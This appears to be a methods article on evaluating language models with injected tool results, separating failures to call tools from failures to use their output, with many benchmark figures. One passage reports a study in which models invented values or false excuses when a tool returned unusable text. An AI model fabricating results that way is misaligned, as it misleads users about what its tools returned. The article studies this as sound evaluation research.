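# Injected Tool Results as a Test of Whether Language Models Can Use Information They Did Not Request

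## Tool calls, injected results and the question the test asks

A language model produces text by continuing the text it has received, called its context. People often want information that is in neither the model's training data nor their question, such as today's price of a share, a row in a company's database or the output of a long calculation. Developers therefore connect models to tools, which are pieces of software whose use the model can request, such as search engines, calculators and databases. An injected tool result is text formatted as a tool's output that an experimenter places in the model's context without the model requesting it. When a model with tools gives a wrong answer, the fault may lie in how it requested information or in how it used the result. Injecting the result lets the experimenter test how the model uses information without relying on the model to request it.

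### The tool-calling loop

The developer's application sends the model a question along with the name, purpose and arguments of each available tool. The model can answer directly or produce a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and fills in its arguments. The application runs the corresponding code and sends the whole conversation back to the model with the output added. The model then answers or makes another call. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, describes roughly this process in five stages, and other providers' systems work similarly.

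Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract in which the application specifies the available operations, the model decides when and how to request them, and outside code executes them. The model never receives that code, only a description of the tool and, later, the returned text. A temperature from a weather service and one typed by hand can therefore look identical in the context, which makes injection possible. Some tools, such as web search, run on the provider's servers instead. The developer normally doesn't write their results, so an experimenter who wants to control the text will usually work with tools that the application runs.

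### Two steps behind one score

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, write the loop as a short chain of functions. Leaving out the developer's standing instructions, and writing *q* for the question and *T* for the set of tools, the chain is:

*c* = Call(*q*, *T*)

*z* = Tool(*c*)

*y* = Answer(*q*, *c*, *z*)

Here *c* is the call, *z* the result and *y* the final answer. The same model computes Call and Answer, at separate times and from different inputs, while ordinary software computes the line between them. Invocation (the top line) is deciding to call a tool, choosing which one and writing its arguments. Exploitation (the bottom line) is using a result already in the context to reach a better answer.

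Suppose a user asks how many Danish kroner 400 Canadian dollars will buy today. The model has a tool that takes a source currency and a target currency and returns a bare number, the amount of the target currency that one unit of the source currency buys. Today that number is 4.65, so the right answer is 1,860 kroner. The model's training data contain an older rate of 5.10.

A wrong answer can come from a failure of invocation. The model may make no call, multiply 400 by the rate it remembers, and answer 2,040. Or it may call the tool with the two currencies swapped. The tool then correctly returns 0.215, the model multiplies as the tool's description specifies, and the answer is 86. A wrong answer can also come from a failure of exploitation, in which the model makes a correct call and receives 4.65 but ignores or misreads it. If it uses the remembered rate instead, it answers 2,040. If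 it takes 4.65 to mean dollars per krone, it divides instead of multiplying and answers 86.

The four failures produce only two wrong numbers, 2,040 and 86, and a fault in either step could produce either number, so grading the final answer does not show which step failed. Averaging over many questions does not help. On questions that no model can answer from memory, a model that obtains the right result for 90% of them and uses 60% of those results correctly scores 54%, the same as a model that obtains the right result for 60% and uses 90% of those correctly.

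Real scores show the same thing. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) has 750 single-question tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Each task requires a tool, which returns a value that contradicts what a model would plausibly remember. GPT-5.4-Mini and Qwen3.6-27B nearly tied, calling the tool and using its output cleanly on 79.14% and 79.33% of the tasks respectively. But Qwen3.6-27B skipped the tool more often (19.87% of tasks against 14.17%), and GPT-5.4-Mini much more often called the tool and then ignored the result (5.48% against 0.67%). When they did call the tool, GPT-5.4-Mini ignored about one result in 16 and Qwen3.6-27B about one in 120.

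Exchange rates may be especially risky. Across 17 of the models, the median rate of ignored results was 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that remembered prices and market values compete with the returned ones, though the gap could also reflect the particular tasks used in each field.

Sorting failures after the fact in this way leaves a gap, because Soni could observe exploitation only where a model had chosen to call a tool. Qwen3.6-27B very rarely ignored results, but that rate comes from the four-fifths of tasks on which it made a call. These figures don't show what it would have done with the right value on the remaining fifth. Those may well be the tasks where it was most confident in its remembered value and most likely to disregard a contradiction. Injecting results makes it possible to test the model on those tasks too.

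Evaluations also differ in what they count as a failure of tool use. In *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) ran 20 models on 1,000 tasks with real tool servers and had another model read the record of each failed run and name the main cause. Of roughly 6,900 failures, 36.7% fell under tool calls and 63.3% under what they call cognitive failures, which include misreading a tool's output. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), an evaluation of agents on accounting work, has a similar list of causes (no tool, the wrong tool, the right tool operated badly, output misinterpreted) but places misinterpretation under tool use. A percentage of "tool failures" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the causes were grouped. The boundary between invocation and exploitation is the moment the result enters the context, so misreading a result counts as a failure of exploitation. This boundary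 is fairly clear for a single question but less clear in a long task, where using one result well often means writing the next call.

### What an injected result is, and what it is not

An experimenter injects a result by writing *z* by hand and putting it in the context before the model has produced any *c*. The model then goes straight to the answering step. Because the usual format ties every tool result to a particular call, the experimenter often writes a matching call too. The experimenter also has to decide which message role the inserted text should have.

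*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) uses injected tool results, although its aim is to keep untrusted text separate from instructions when a model grades answers. In some conditions, the prompt already includes a tool call, written as if the model had made it, and the tool message that replies to it. Tool choice is set to "none", which stops OpenAI's models from attempting calls of their own but is not guaranteed to stop other models.

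People also speak of "simulated tools" and "mock results" for two other arrangements, and in both of them the model still has to call.

One method uses a second language model to imitate the tool. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) train agents this way in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*. When the agent calls a tool, a model with 8 billion parameters reads the conversation and invents a plausible output. They argue that the output's accuracy matters little for training. An agent learning to look up the weather in Seattle has to choose the right tool, pass the right city and date, read the returned fields and answer consistently with them, and it can practise all of that on invented weather. The argument is reasonable for training but applies poorly to a test of exploitation, because the experimenter needs to know exactly what the result contained and whether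 it was true.

In the other arrangement, the tool is a stub that returns a canned reply. In a toy example from OpenAI's guide, a horoscope function predicts a friendship with a baby otter whatever the star sign. Soni's tools are of this type, and so are those of Sethi and colleagues, who force the model to make a call and then return the same unusable text however often it tries again. They call this text an "injected" payload, but it is not an injected result in the sense used here, because the model asked for it and wrote the arguments. Their design still gives a clear view of the answering step, because it holds the result constant. Under one prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash never made up a value or a false excuse when the returned text reported an error, but it did one or the other in 45.3% of cases when the text reported success with the value blacked out. The model had made its call in both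 situations, so the difference arose in how it used the reply.

Some systems mix the two. In *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded the outputs of 993 real tools and built a substitute that answers an agent's calls from the recordings. When a call nearly matches a recorded one, a language model either selects the fitting recording or writes a new reply based on the closest ones. The substitute rejected 34.7% of 124,765 calls with an error message, and 78.9% of the replies it did deliver were exact copies of real outputs. An evaluation on such a system still depends on invocation, perhaps heavily, because a call that differs too much from the recordings returns only an error.

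An injected result differs from all of these in that the model did not request it. The realism of the text does not distinguish them, since an injected result may be a faithful copy of real output and the reply to a genuine call may be made up.

### Earlier tests that supplied the evidence

Tests that supply the evidence, so as to measure only how well a system uses it, are older than tool calling. In reading comprehension tests of the 2010s, a system received a paragraph and a question about it, and did not have to find the paragraph itself. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) measured how much this helped. Its system matched the reference answer exactly on 69.5% of questions when it had the right paragraph, on 49.4% when it had the right article, and on 27.1% when it had to search all of Wikipedia. For 77.8% of questions, the answer appeared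 somewhere in the five articles that the search component returned. Searching explains only part of the fall from 69.5% to 27.1%, because, as Chen and colleagues point out, people had written the questions while looking at the paragraph, and many became ambiguous without it. The paragraph therefore helped to clarify the question as well as supply the answer, and an injected result can mix these two roles in the same way if the task is badly worded.

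The word "oracle", now used for results known to be correct, had a prominent early use in software engineering. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 2,294 reported problems from public code repositories and asked models to write the fixes. A repository is far too long to fit in a model's context, so they compared two ways of choosing what to show: a standard keyword search, and an "oracle" setting that supplied the files changed by the human developers' accepted fix. Claude 2, the best model in their main comparison, solved 1.96% of the problems with the search and 4.8% with the oracle files. When they cut those files down to the changed lines and the surrounding code, it solved 5.9%.

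These rates are for models from 2023, but the pattern is still instructive. At one common length limit, the search found none of the right files in almost half the cases. Supplying the right files more than doubled the score, but more than nine problems in ten remained unsolved. Jimenez and colleagues also note that the oracle is imperfect, since understanding a fix may require files that the fix does not change. Failure with oracle files therefore does not fully show that a model cannot use sufficient evidence. The setting is still in use. *SWE-Opt* (2026), a benchmark on making code run faster, has an oracle condition that uses a record stored in advance to load the files the developers changed, and a second condition that searches the repository at test time.

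These older designs put the evidence in the prompt as plain material for the task. An injected result puts it where a tool's output would go, in the same format, which is closer to the situation of a model that has just made a successful call.

### Why it matters which step failed

A model that does not request information needs a different repair from one that cannot use it. Bandi and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 Pro made no tool call at all in 40.1% of its failures on tasks that required outside evidence. In such cases, the model may still be able to tell when it needs a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes an experiment in which six models first answered without tools, to identify the tasks they could not do unaided. A simple classifier was then trained to predict this from each model's internal activity before it had written a word. Given one task that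 needed a tool and one that did not, the classifier ranked the first as more likely to need one between 89% and 96% of the time. The proposed repair is a short steering sentence added to the model's output, which improves its decisions about when to call tools.

That sentence could not have helped with the failures that Sethi and colleagues studied, because every model had already called a tool. They reduced the share of dishonest responses from 14.10% to 0.87% by instructing the model to write a line, before replying, stating whether the tool had returned a usable value. This instruction would not help a model that never calls a tool.

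Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model in Soni's comparison, used its tools cleanly on 47.32% of the tasks that needed them. It skipped the call on 20.64% of those tasks and ignored the result on 30.43%, so more of its failures came after the information had arrived. A developer who saw only the 47.32% figure might train the model to call tools more often, which could waste a good deal of effort, since it already called a tool on 98.39% of the tasks that needed none.

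## Choosing the conditions to compare

To find out which step failed, an experimenter runs the same questions under five conditions that vary how much of the work the model has to do. The conditions range from no tool to free use of one.

| Condition | What the model receives | Who decides to call | Who writes the arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | The question | Nobody | Nobody |
| No-information control | The question and an injected message with no useful content | Experimenter | Experimenter |
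| Given result | The question and an injected result | Experimenter | Experimenter |
| Forced call | The question and a tool that it must call | Experimenter | Model |
| Free choice | The question and a tool that it may call | Model | Model |

The no-tool score shows what the model can do from memory and reasoning. The no-information control adds a message that looks like a tool result, and the given-result condition puts information into that message. In the forced-call condition, the model has to write its own query, and the result may be less useful than what the experimenter would have supplied. In the free-choice condition, the model also has to decide whether to call the tool.

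### Three differences

Subtracting the accuracies in pairs gives three quantities:

Value of the information = given result − no-information control

Cost of the model's own queries = given result − forced call

Cost of its decisions about calling = forced call − free choice

The value of the information measures how well the model exploits it. The two losses add up to the total loss from invocation, which is performance with the given result minus performance under free choice.

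The difference in performance measures the loss due to the model's queries only if the real tool would have returned the injected result to a good query. If the experimenter injects the right answer, but the real tool is a search engine that often misses it, the difference also includes the search engine's failures. The loss due to the model's decisions about when to call the tool is a net figure, because skipping a call hurts performance if the result would have helped and improves it if the result would have misled the model. This loss is negative when the gains are larger.

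People often report the benefit of tools as free choice minus no tool. That figure combines all three quantities with the effect of the extra message:

Free choice − no tool = (no-information control − no tool) + value of the information − cost of queries − cost of decisions

A benefit of zero could mean that the information was useless, or that it was valuable and the model hardly ever asked for it.

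### Which conditions a study needs

A study that tests only whether a model can use information needs the given result and the no-information control, but not a working tool. A developer deciding whether to train a model to write better queries should compare the given result with the forced call. One considering changes to the instructions about when to call should compare the forced call with free choice. Someone deciding whether to add search to a product need only compare free choice with no tool, since users will get the result of the whole process. The no-tool condition also identifies the questions that the model already answers correctly, where no result can raise the score.

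Reusing the no-tool score as the baseline for the injected result saves a run but leaves the difference between the two scores ambiguous, because the injected message changes more than the information available. It lengthens the context, implies that the question called for a tool, and may hint at what kind of answer the experimenter wants.

In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured a similar effect for tools that the model calls itself. Their "constant tools" work as usual but always return "no information". On 500 questions about financial tables, Gemma-3-12B scored 0.71 when it reasoned without tools, 0.61 with working tools and 0.29 with constant tools. Working tools therefore lowered the score by 0.10 overall, because the procedure around the tools lowered it by 0.42 and the returned values raised it by only 0.32. Repeated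 calling probably caused some of the 0.42 drop, since four of the six models kept calling the constant tools until they reached the six-call limit on between 17% and 68% of the table questions. An injected message avoids this problem. In the study's three multiple-choice subjects, the constant tools changed accuracy by at most 0.10 in either direction compared with answering directly, but 0.10 is still as large as many of the effects that people want to measure.

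### Forcing a call in practice

The main providers have settings for most of these conditions. In OpenAI's interface, "auto" lets the model choose freely, "required" makes it call at least one tool, naming a function makes it call that function, and "none" gives the no-tool condition.

Forcing a call can change other things as well. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's software forces a call by writing the beginning of the model's reply, so the model gives no explanation first, even if the prompt asks for one. Anthropic says its tests found no loss of performance from the missing explanation. Forcing also doesn't work with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it replies. An experimenter who allows thinking under free choice and turns it off for the forced call will measure the effect of thinking along with the effect of the decision.

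Some models don't accept forced calls. *Tool choice* (Albert, 2024), an Anthropic tutorial since updated for newer models, notes that Claude Haiku 5.5 accepts them but that Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 return an error. For those models it recommends an explicit instruction to use the tool. The experimenter then has to check how often the model follows that instruction. Forcing a call to one tool also doesn't prevent the model from calling others. When Albert forced Haiku 5.5 to rate the sentiment of a post about adopting cats, the model also called a calculator to add four and two.

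### Need, utility and affordability

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, ran three of the five conditions, which they call No Tool, Always Tool and Self-Decision, on GPT-5.5 and six open models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters. They wanted to judge each call separately, and they define three terms for this.

A model *needs* the tool on a question if its score without the tool falls below a chosen quality standard. The *utility* of the tool is the score with the tool minus the score without it, and can be negative. *Affordability* is whether the gain justifies the price of the call. If the budget allows only *K* calls, the best policy is to use them on the *K* questions with the largest positive utility. Scores run from 0 to 1, so utility cannot exceed 1 minus the no-tool score. The same limit applies to an injected result, so a test made up mostly of questions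 the model can already answer will show little gain from the information, however well the model uses it.

The models had a web search tool for three tasks and a calculator for the other three. The search tasks were 500 requests to describe an entity mentioned in real chat logs (the Entity task), 500 questions from real users (InVivoQuery) and 314 short factual questions from a function-calling benchmark, BFCL. The calculator tasks were word problems with large numbers, chains of multiplications, and squares of numbers with up to 40 digits. For the Entity task, GPT-4o split each answer into claims and checked them on the web. The score is the share of claims it found correct.

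These are the Entity scores, with, in brackets, the share of entities that led to a call. The optimum uses the higher of the first two scores for each entity.

| Model | No Tool | Always Tool | Self-Decision | Optimum in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
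| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |

Mistral is the simplest case. It scored 0.70 without the tool and 0.83 when it had to search, so searching raised its score by 0.13. When it could choose whether to search, it made no calls and scored 0.70 again, losing the entire 0.13. (One appendix table lists 172 calls here, but the other tables show zero, which better fits a score identical to the no-tool score.) Mistral could call the tool, since it searched for 44% of the InVivoQuery questions and 80% of the BFCL ones. The Entity prompt's instruction to write "what you know about" the entity may invite an answer from memory, although several other models searched nearly every time.

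GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.61 without search, 0.76 when it had to search, and 0.72 when it could choose. Its choices about when to search lowered its score by 0.04 compared with forced search, but it still got nearly three quarters of the benefit while searching for 30% of the entities. Forced search made some descriptions worse. Of the 350 entities on which the model needed help, 154 moved up to a higher score band, but 48 of the 150 it had already described well moved down. For example, when asked about "Sky Blue", it described the colour correctly from memory and scored 1. With search results, it wrote about Coventry City football club and a women's team in New Jersey, and scored 0.58.

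GPT-5.5 gained little from searching on average. It scored 0.85 without the tool, 0.86 with forced searches and 0.85 when it could choose, even though it chose to search for about a third of the entities. Scores rose for some entities and fell for others, so the average barely changed.

Models can score higher when they choose whether to search than when they must search every time. On InVivoQuery, GPT-OSS scored 0.53 without search, 0.45 with forced search and 0.57 with free choice, a gain of 0.12 over forced search.

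Always Tool forces a call rather than injecting a result. The software required a search, and the model wrote the query. If the model didn't ask for the tool, the software searched for the user's question. Wu and colleagues can therefore measure how much accuracy the model loses by deciding badly when to use a tool, but not how much it loses by writing poor queries or how much the information itself would help. This matters most for Llama3.2-3B with the calculator. On the chains of multiplications, it scored 0.17 unaided and 0.00 with the tool, and it got none of the 1,000 long squares right either way. Wu and colleagues conclude that it failed either to use the calculator or to work the output into its answer. Injecting the correct product would show which, because the calls would be at fault if the model copied the product correctly, whereas better calls would not be enough if it still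 gave wrong answers.

They also tested affordability by telling each model the price of a call and giving it a $10,000 budget for the task. Most models searched less as the price rose but still overspent, and when they had to work out for themselves how many calls remained, none kept its spending under control. Small classifiers trained on the open models' internal activity predicted need better than most models' own statements did. Utility was much harder to predict. Predicting it means anticipating both the tool's output and the model's success in using that output, and a forced call doesn't separate those two factors either.

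### Why the optimum in hindsight is too high

GPT-5.5's optimum of 0.94 suggests that better decisions about searching could add 0.09 to its score. Wu and colleagues call the optimum an upper bound because it uses both outcomes, which no model could know in advance. Chance also inflates it, since picking the better of two noisy scores favours whichever one was lucky.

The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them. GPT-5.5's two scores average 0.855, so an optimum of 0.94 means that its scores with and without search differed by about 0.17 on average per entity. Some of that difference is the real effect of searching, but some may be random, because GPT-5.5 ran at temperature 1, where the same prompt can produce different answers, and the judge may not score every answer consistently. A second no-tool run would help estimate the random part. Taking the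 better of two no-tool scores for each entity would also give an average above 0.85, and the excess would be due entirely to chance because both runs would use the same condition. The open models ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness in their answers but none of it in the judging.

Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, analyses the same problem for systems that choose which model should answer a question. If two options each succeed half the time, independently, the system will be right half the time whichever one it picks beforehand. Giving credit whenever at least one succeeds produces a score of 1 − ½ × ½, or 0.75. Chen used 30 stored answers per question from each of 11 models and treated the models' successes as independent. He estimated that this scoring exceeds the best advance choice by 0.4 percentage points on school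 arithmetic and 5.1 on graduate-level science questions.

One remedy is to make the choice on one set of runs and score it on another. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) did this when selecting the best number of sampled answers to include in a majority vote for each science problem. Scoring on separate runs lowered the optimum by 2.2 points for a Qwen model and 2.6 for a Llama model. A comparison of tool conditions would need at least two runs of each condition on every question.

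### The free-choice score depends on the wording

Free choice, where the model decides whether to call a tool, is the condition closest to normal use. It is also the hardest to measure consistently, because small changes to the prompt can alter how often a model calls a tool. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave six open models the same questions in five wordings, none of which mentioned tools. A separate description of the tools, which stayed the same, came before the questions. In one set of 504 multiple-choice questions about molecules, a tool could compute each answer directly, and models that called it were right at least 97% of the time.

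For three of the models, the table below shows the share of these questions on which the model made a call, averaged over the five wordings. The number in brackets is the gap, in percentage points, between the wordings with the highest and lowest shares.

| Set-up | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 84% (43) | 50% (27) | 89% (22) |
| Same closing instruction in every wording | 83% (35) | 68% (21) | 95% (8) |
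| Different description of the tools | 97% (7) | 94% (6) | 100% (0) |
| Software rejects a first answer made without a call | 99% (1) | 77% (14) | 91% (21) |

Phi-4 shows how missing calls affect a score. With the original prompts, it called the tools on half the questions, where it would have been right about 98% of the time. If it did as well on the other half as it did with no tools (52%), it would score 75% overall, which matches its actual score. When the experimenters put the tool's report straight into the prompt, it scored 98%, so nearly all of the gap came from missing calls. A new description of the tools, with the questions unchanged, was enough to raise its call rate to 94%. The supplied report is close to an injected tool result, except that it sits in the prompt as ordinary text. Supplying the report also made the scores much steadier. Across the three multiple-choice subjects,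 no model's accuracy varied by more than 6 percentage points from one wording to another.

In the last row, the software rejected a model's first answer if it came without a tool call, but accepted a second one. Phi-4 still made no call on 23% of the questions. Treating this condition as a true forced call would therefore make the forced score minus the free score understate how much Phi-4's decisions about when to call hurt its performance.

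Asking for a bare answer discouraged tool calls the most. Qwen2.5-72B called a tool on at most 3% of questions when the prompt told it to respond with only the option letter, and on at least 61% under each of the other wordings. When that instruction was removed, it called every time. A model might understandably take "only the letter" to rule out a tool call, but a benchmark writer could easily add the phrase just to make the answers easier to grade.

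These are fairly small or old models using a plain-text calling format that the experimenters devised. Qwen3 models with 14 billion or more parameters called the tool under almost every wording, and when three of the models used their built-in calling format, they called it on every molecule question. But on mathematics problems, where a tool supplies only part of the solution, Qwen3-8B's call rate with the built-in format still ranged from 24% to 84%.

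Changing a single verb in a request can be enough to change whether a model calls a tool. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, built pairs of coding requests that differ only in a word such as "write" or "discuss". In each pair, the first version led to a tool call and the second to a plain reply. They kept only pairs that behaved this way, so the pairs show that the switch can happen but not how often it does. "Discuss" also means something different from "write", so a model that responds differently may be doing the right thing.

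Instructions about the tool itself are no safer. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, telling models that calls were expensive reduced calls even on problems they could not solve without the tool. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to reason first about whether it needed a tool lowered its accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it described the call it intended to make but then failed to produce a valid one. Its free-choice score in that experiment therefore reflects a formatting failure more than a judgement about when to call.

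The drop in score caused by a model's decisions about tool use therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. An experimenter should keep the wording the same across all conditions, repeat the comparison under several wordings, and publish the call rate beside each free-choice score. Otherwise even the ranking of two models may result from the wording alone. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared 15 pairs of models on the molecule questions. Under free choice, 4 pairs changed places, with each model ahead by more than 0.05 under at least one wording. No pair changed places in this way when the models answered without tools.

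## Deciding what the injected result says

How much an injected result helps depends on what the experimenter writes in it. If the result states the answer, the model only has to repeat it. If the result is a long page of data with the relevant figure somewhere in the middle, the model has to find the figure, interpret it and work out the answer. Both tasks are exploitation, but a model may be good at one and bad at the other.

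### One question with three results

One of the tasks that Lu and colleagues built from recorded tool outputs asks whether amazon.com or netflix.com has the older registration, and by how many years. The answer is amazon.com, by three years. The tool looks up public registration records, and an experimenter could inject any of these results:

| Version | Text of the result | Work left for the model |
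|---|---|---|
| Final answer | amazon.com was registered first, 3 years before netflix.com | Repeat it |
| Decisive facts | amazon.com: registered 1994; netflix.com: registered 1997 | Compare and subtract |
| Full output | netflix.com: updated 2021, expires 2029, created 1997, status active; amazon.com: updated 2023, expires 2030, created 1994, status active | Pick the right field, then compare and subtract |

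The registration years come from the task, and the other details are invented. With these dates, a model that reads the wrong field gives a recognisable wrong answer. It will answer "netflix.com, by two years" if it compares the "updated" dates, and "netflix.com, by one year" if it compares the "expires" dates.

The version with the decisive facts lists amazon.com first, so a model that just names the first item gets half the answer right. This is a small case of answer leakage, in which the model gets all or part of the answer by a route the experimenter did not intend. Memory is another such route. Amazon began in 1994 and Netflix in 1997, so a model that knows the companies' history can guess the answer without reading the injected result. Two obscure domains would make a better test.

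### The final answer

Injecting the final answer tests whether the model accepts and reports what a tool returned. Success is weak evidence of ability, because the model only has to copy the answer. Failure is more informative because the model had no searching or calculation left to do, so it must have distrusted the result, overlooked it, or given the answer in a form that the grader did not accept.

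Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, ran this test on 542 short factual questions. They asked five small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) for a best guess without a tool, then repeated each question with an injected tool result. When the guess had been wrong and the injected result was right, the four models trained to follow instructions answered correctly 86.0% to 93.1% of the time. Experimenters should compare scores on harder versions of the result with a ceiling like this one rather than with 100%.

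The injected result contains the answer by design, but the question can also reveal it. Varlamov and colleagues removed 30 candidate questions that revealed their own answer, depended on missing context or had an invalid reference answer. The model can also get the same kind of result by calling a calculator itself, which helps to measure how much the calling procedure reduces its performance.

### The decisive facts

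If the result supplies the facts without the conclusion, the model has to combine them itself. If it succeeds with the facts but fails with the full output, it probably has trouble finding or reading the facts in that output. If it fails with the facts but succeeds with the final answer, either it reasoned badly or the facts were not sufficient. The main leakage risk is the choice of facts, since the model can infer from a result with only two dates that those dates matter. The accompanying call can also reveal what matters. If the question is which of ten companies made a loss and the injected call looks up only one, the model can probably guess the answer without reading the result.

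*EarthVerse* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares several levels of help on much longer tasks. Its benchmark has 405 investigations of floods, heat waves and other natural hazards. Each gives an agent a package of files, typically 34, and a question that does not say which files matter. A solution draws on about seven sources. On a small set of these tasks, GPT-5.5 received one of four kinds of oracle help. None of them stated the answer, and the agent still had to carry out the investigation with its tools.

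The overall score is the average of two marks out of 100, one for the answer and one for the research process.

| Help | What it contained | Overall score | Change (95% interval) | Answer mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.39 | – | 66.90 |
| Relevant files | Names of the files used in the reference solution | 81.11 | +14.72 (5.48 to 24.69) | 79.46 |
| Evidence map | The role of each source, and some intermediate quantities | 77.73 | +11.34 (2.34 to 21.25) | 76.96 |
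| Tool names | The useful types of tool | 68.58 | +2.19 (−3.55 to 7.28) | 68.53 |
| Plan | A short plan of the analysis | 65.84 | −0.54 (−7.07 to 4.35) | 65.19 |

Only the help with locating evidence had a clear effect, which suggests that GPT-5.5 lost more points by missing the right files than by planning badly or choosing the wrong tools. Part of the overall gain is automatic, because the process mark includes credit for choosing the right sources and the list of files names them. The answer mark is less affected by this, and it still rose by 12.56 points with the list and 10.06 with the map.

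The agent scored 3.38 points lower with the evidence map than with a bare list of files, even though the map supplied some quantities that the agent would otherwise have had to work out. The intervals are so wide that the difference could easily be chance. Cui and colleagues point out that an agent with a summary has to decide whether to trust it or reopen the sources. The agent opened 8.55 files per task with the map and 11.30 with the list.

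An agent can do worse when given all the evidence at once than when it looks for the evidence itself. In a separate comparison at high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5's answer mark was 72.41 when it opened files itself, 24.17 when the prompt contained a compressed version of the package, and 8.80 when the prompt contained the full text of the readable files. With everything in the prompt, the model also couldn't run calculations or go back to a source, so the gap doesn't measure reading alone. Still, a given-result score is not always an upper limit on what the model can do with its tools.

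### A full output

Success is most convincing when the injected result is a realistic full output, because the model has to do everything it would do after a good call of its own. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have been able to reason correctly from the relevant facts but failed to find or understand them due to the output's length, its layout or an ambiguous label.

*How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) measured this difficulty by giving models tool outputs and asking questions about them, so the models did not have to call the tools themselves. The outputs were real responses from six web services covering hotels, hotel rooms, car hire, aircraft seats, shoes and company filings. They were in JSON, a text format made of nested, labelled fields, and their average length ranged from 24,000 to 74,000 characters, depending on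 the service. Of the 1,298 questions, 580 required extracting a single value, 394 required filtering for all the entries that met a condition, and 324 required aggregating several entries into a figure or list.

Fifteen models either answered directly or wrote a short program to extract the answer from the response. These are the shares of exactly correct answers for three of them:

| Model and method | All | Extraction | Filtering | Aggregation |
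|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, direct | 70.0% | 94.8% | 41.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, program | 62.4% | 65.3% | 50.0% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o, direct | 65.8% | 91.4% | 44.4% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o, program | 70.3% | 72.6% | 63.7% | 74.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, direct | 28.4% | 30.9% | 0.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, program | 75.4% | 78.3% | 60.4% | 88.6% |

Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o were good at looking up one value and much worse at checking every entry against a condition. Writing a program helped with filtering and aggregation but made extraction less accurate. Overall, 13 of the 15 models scored better with programs than with direct answers, but 10 were better at extraction when they answered directly. Adding a description of the response's structure raised GPT-OSS-120B's score with programs to 83.2%, ahead of the other 14 models.

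GPT-OSS-120B's score of zero on filtering probably reflects the form of its replies more than its reading ability, since grading required an exact match and replies were limited to 1,000 tokens. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. The choice between a direct answer and a program may still matter, because a test that allows only one could underrate a model that is good at the other.

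The length of a tool response and the position of the answer within it had large effects on some models' accuracy. Kate and colleagues combined records into responses of 10,000 to 80,000 tokens. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7% and Mistral Large's by 91% between the shortest and longest responses. In the longest responses, models tended to do better when the record with the answer came near the end. Moving that record changed accuracy by 5% for GPT-4o and 75% for Mistral Large. An experimenter who injects long outputs should therefore vary the position of the decisive fact or keep it the same in every condition.

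Kate and colleagues also ran something close to a direct comparison between full outputs and the decisive facts alone. They used the code that computes each correct answer to cut the response down to the parts that code needed, from an average of 60,968 characters to 5,056. Accuracy rose by 8 to 38 points, depending on the model. Some of that gain may have come from the shortened responses giving away part of the answer. For example, the hotel room service returns three similar fields for a room's name, and if only the right one is kept, the model no longer has to choose between them. Full outputs can also give away answers. If a tool lists hotels from cheapest to most expensive, a model can name the cheapest without comparing prices.

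### A recorded output

The easiest way to make a full output realistic is to record one from a real call. A model that succeeds with the recording can use what the tool returned in that call, but a model may fail because the recording doesn't contain the answer, as sometimes happens with pages that real tools return. For each type of question, Kate and colleagues guarded against this by writing a program that computed the correct answer from the recorded response.

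The correct answer also has to match the recorded tool output. Lu and colleagues note that weather and share-price tools return different outputs for the same call at different times, and that fortune-telling tools return something random every time. They therefore took each correct answer from one recorded output, and their substitute for the live tools favoured recordings from the current task.

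That preference could leak answers by giving the right output to an agent that had made the wrong call. Lu and colleagues checked for this by comparing the agents' calls with those recorded in the reference solution. In successful runs, 75.8% of calls matched a recorded call exactly, while in failed runs 66.8% differed substantially from any recorded call. If the preference had leaked answers, more of the badly wrong calls should have led to success. The check is reassuring but indirect, as 13.8% of the calls in successful runs also differed substantially. Switching the preference off would be a more direct test, although it would make some of the correct answers wrong.

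### An output written by another model

When no real tool is available, another model can write the tool's output. The tested model's success or failure is hard to interpret until someone has checked that text, since it may contain errors or state the answer outright.

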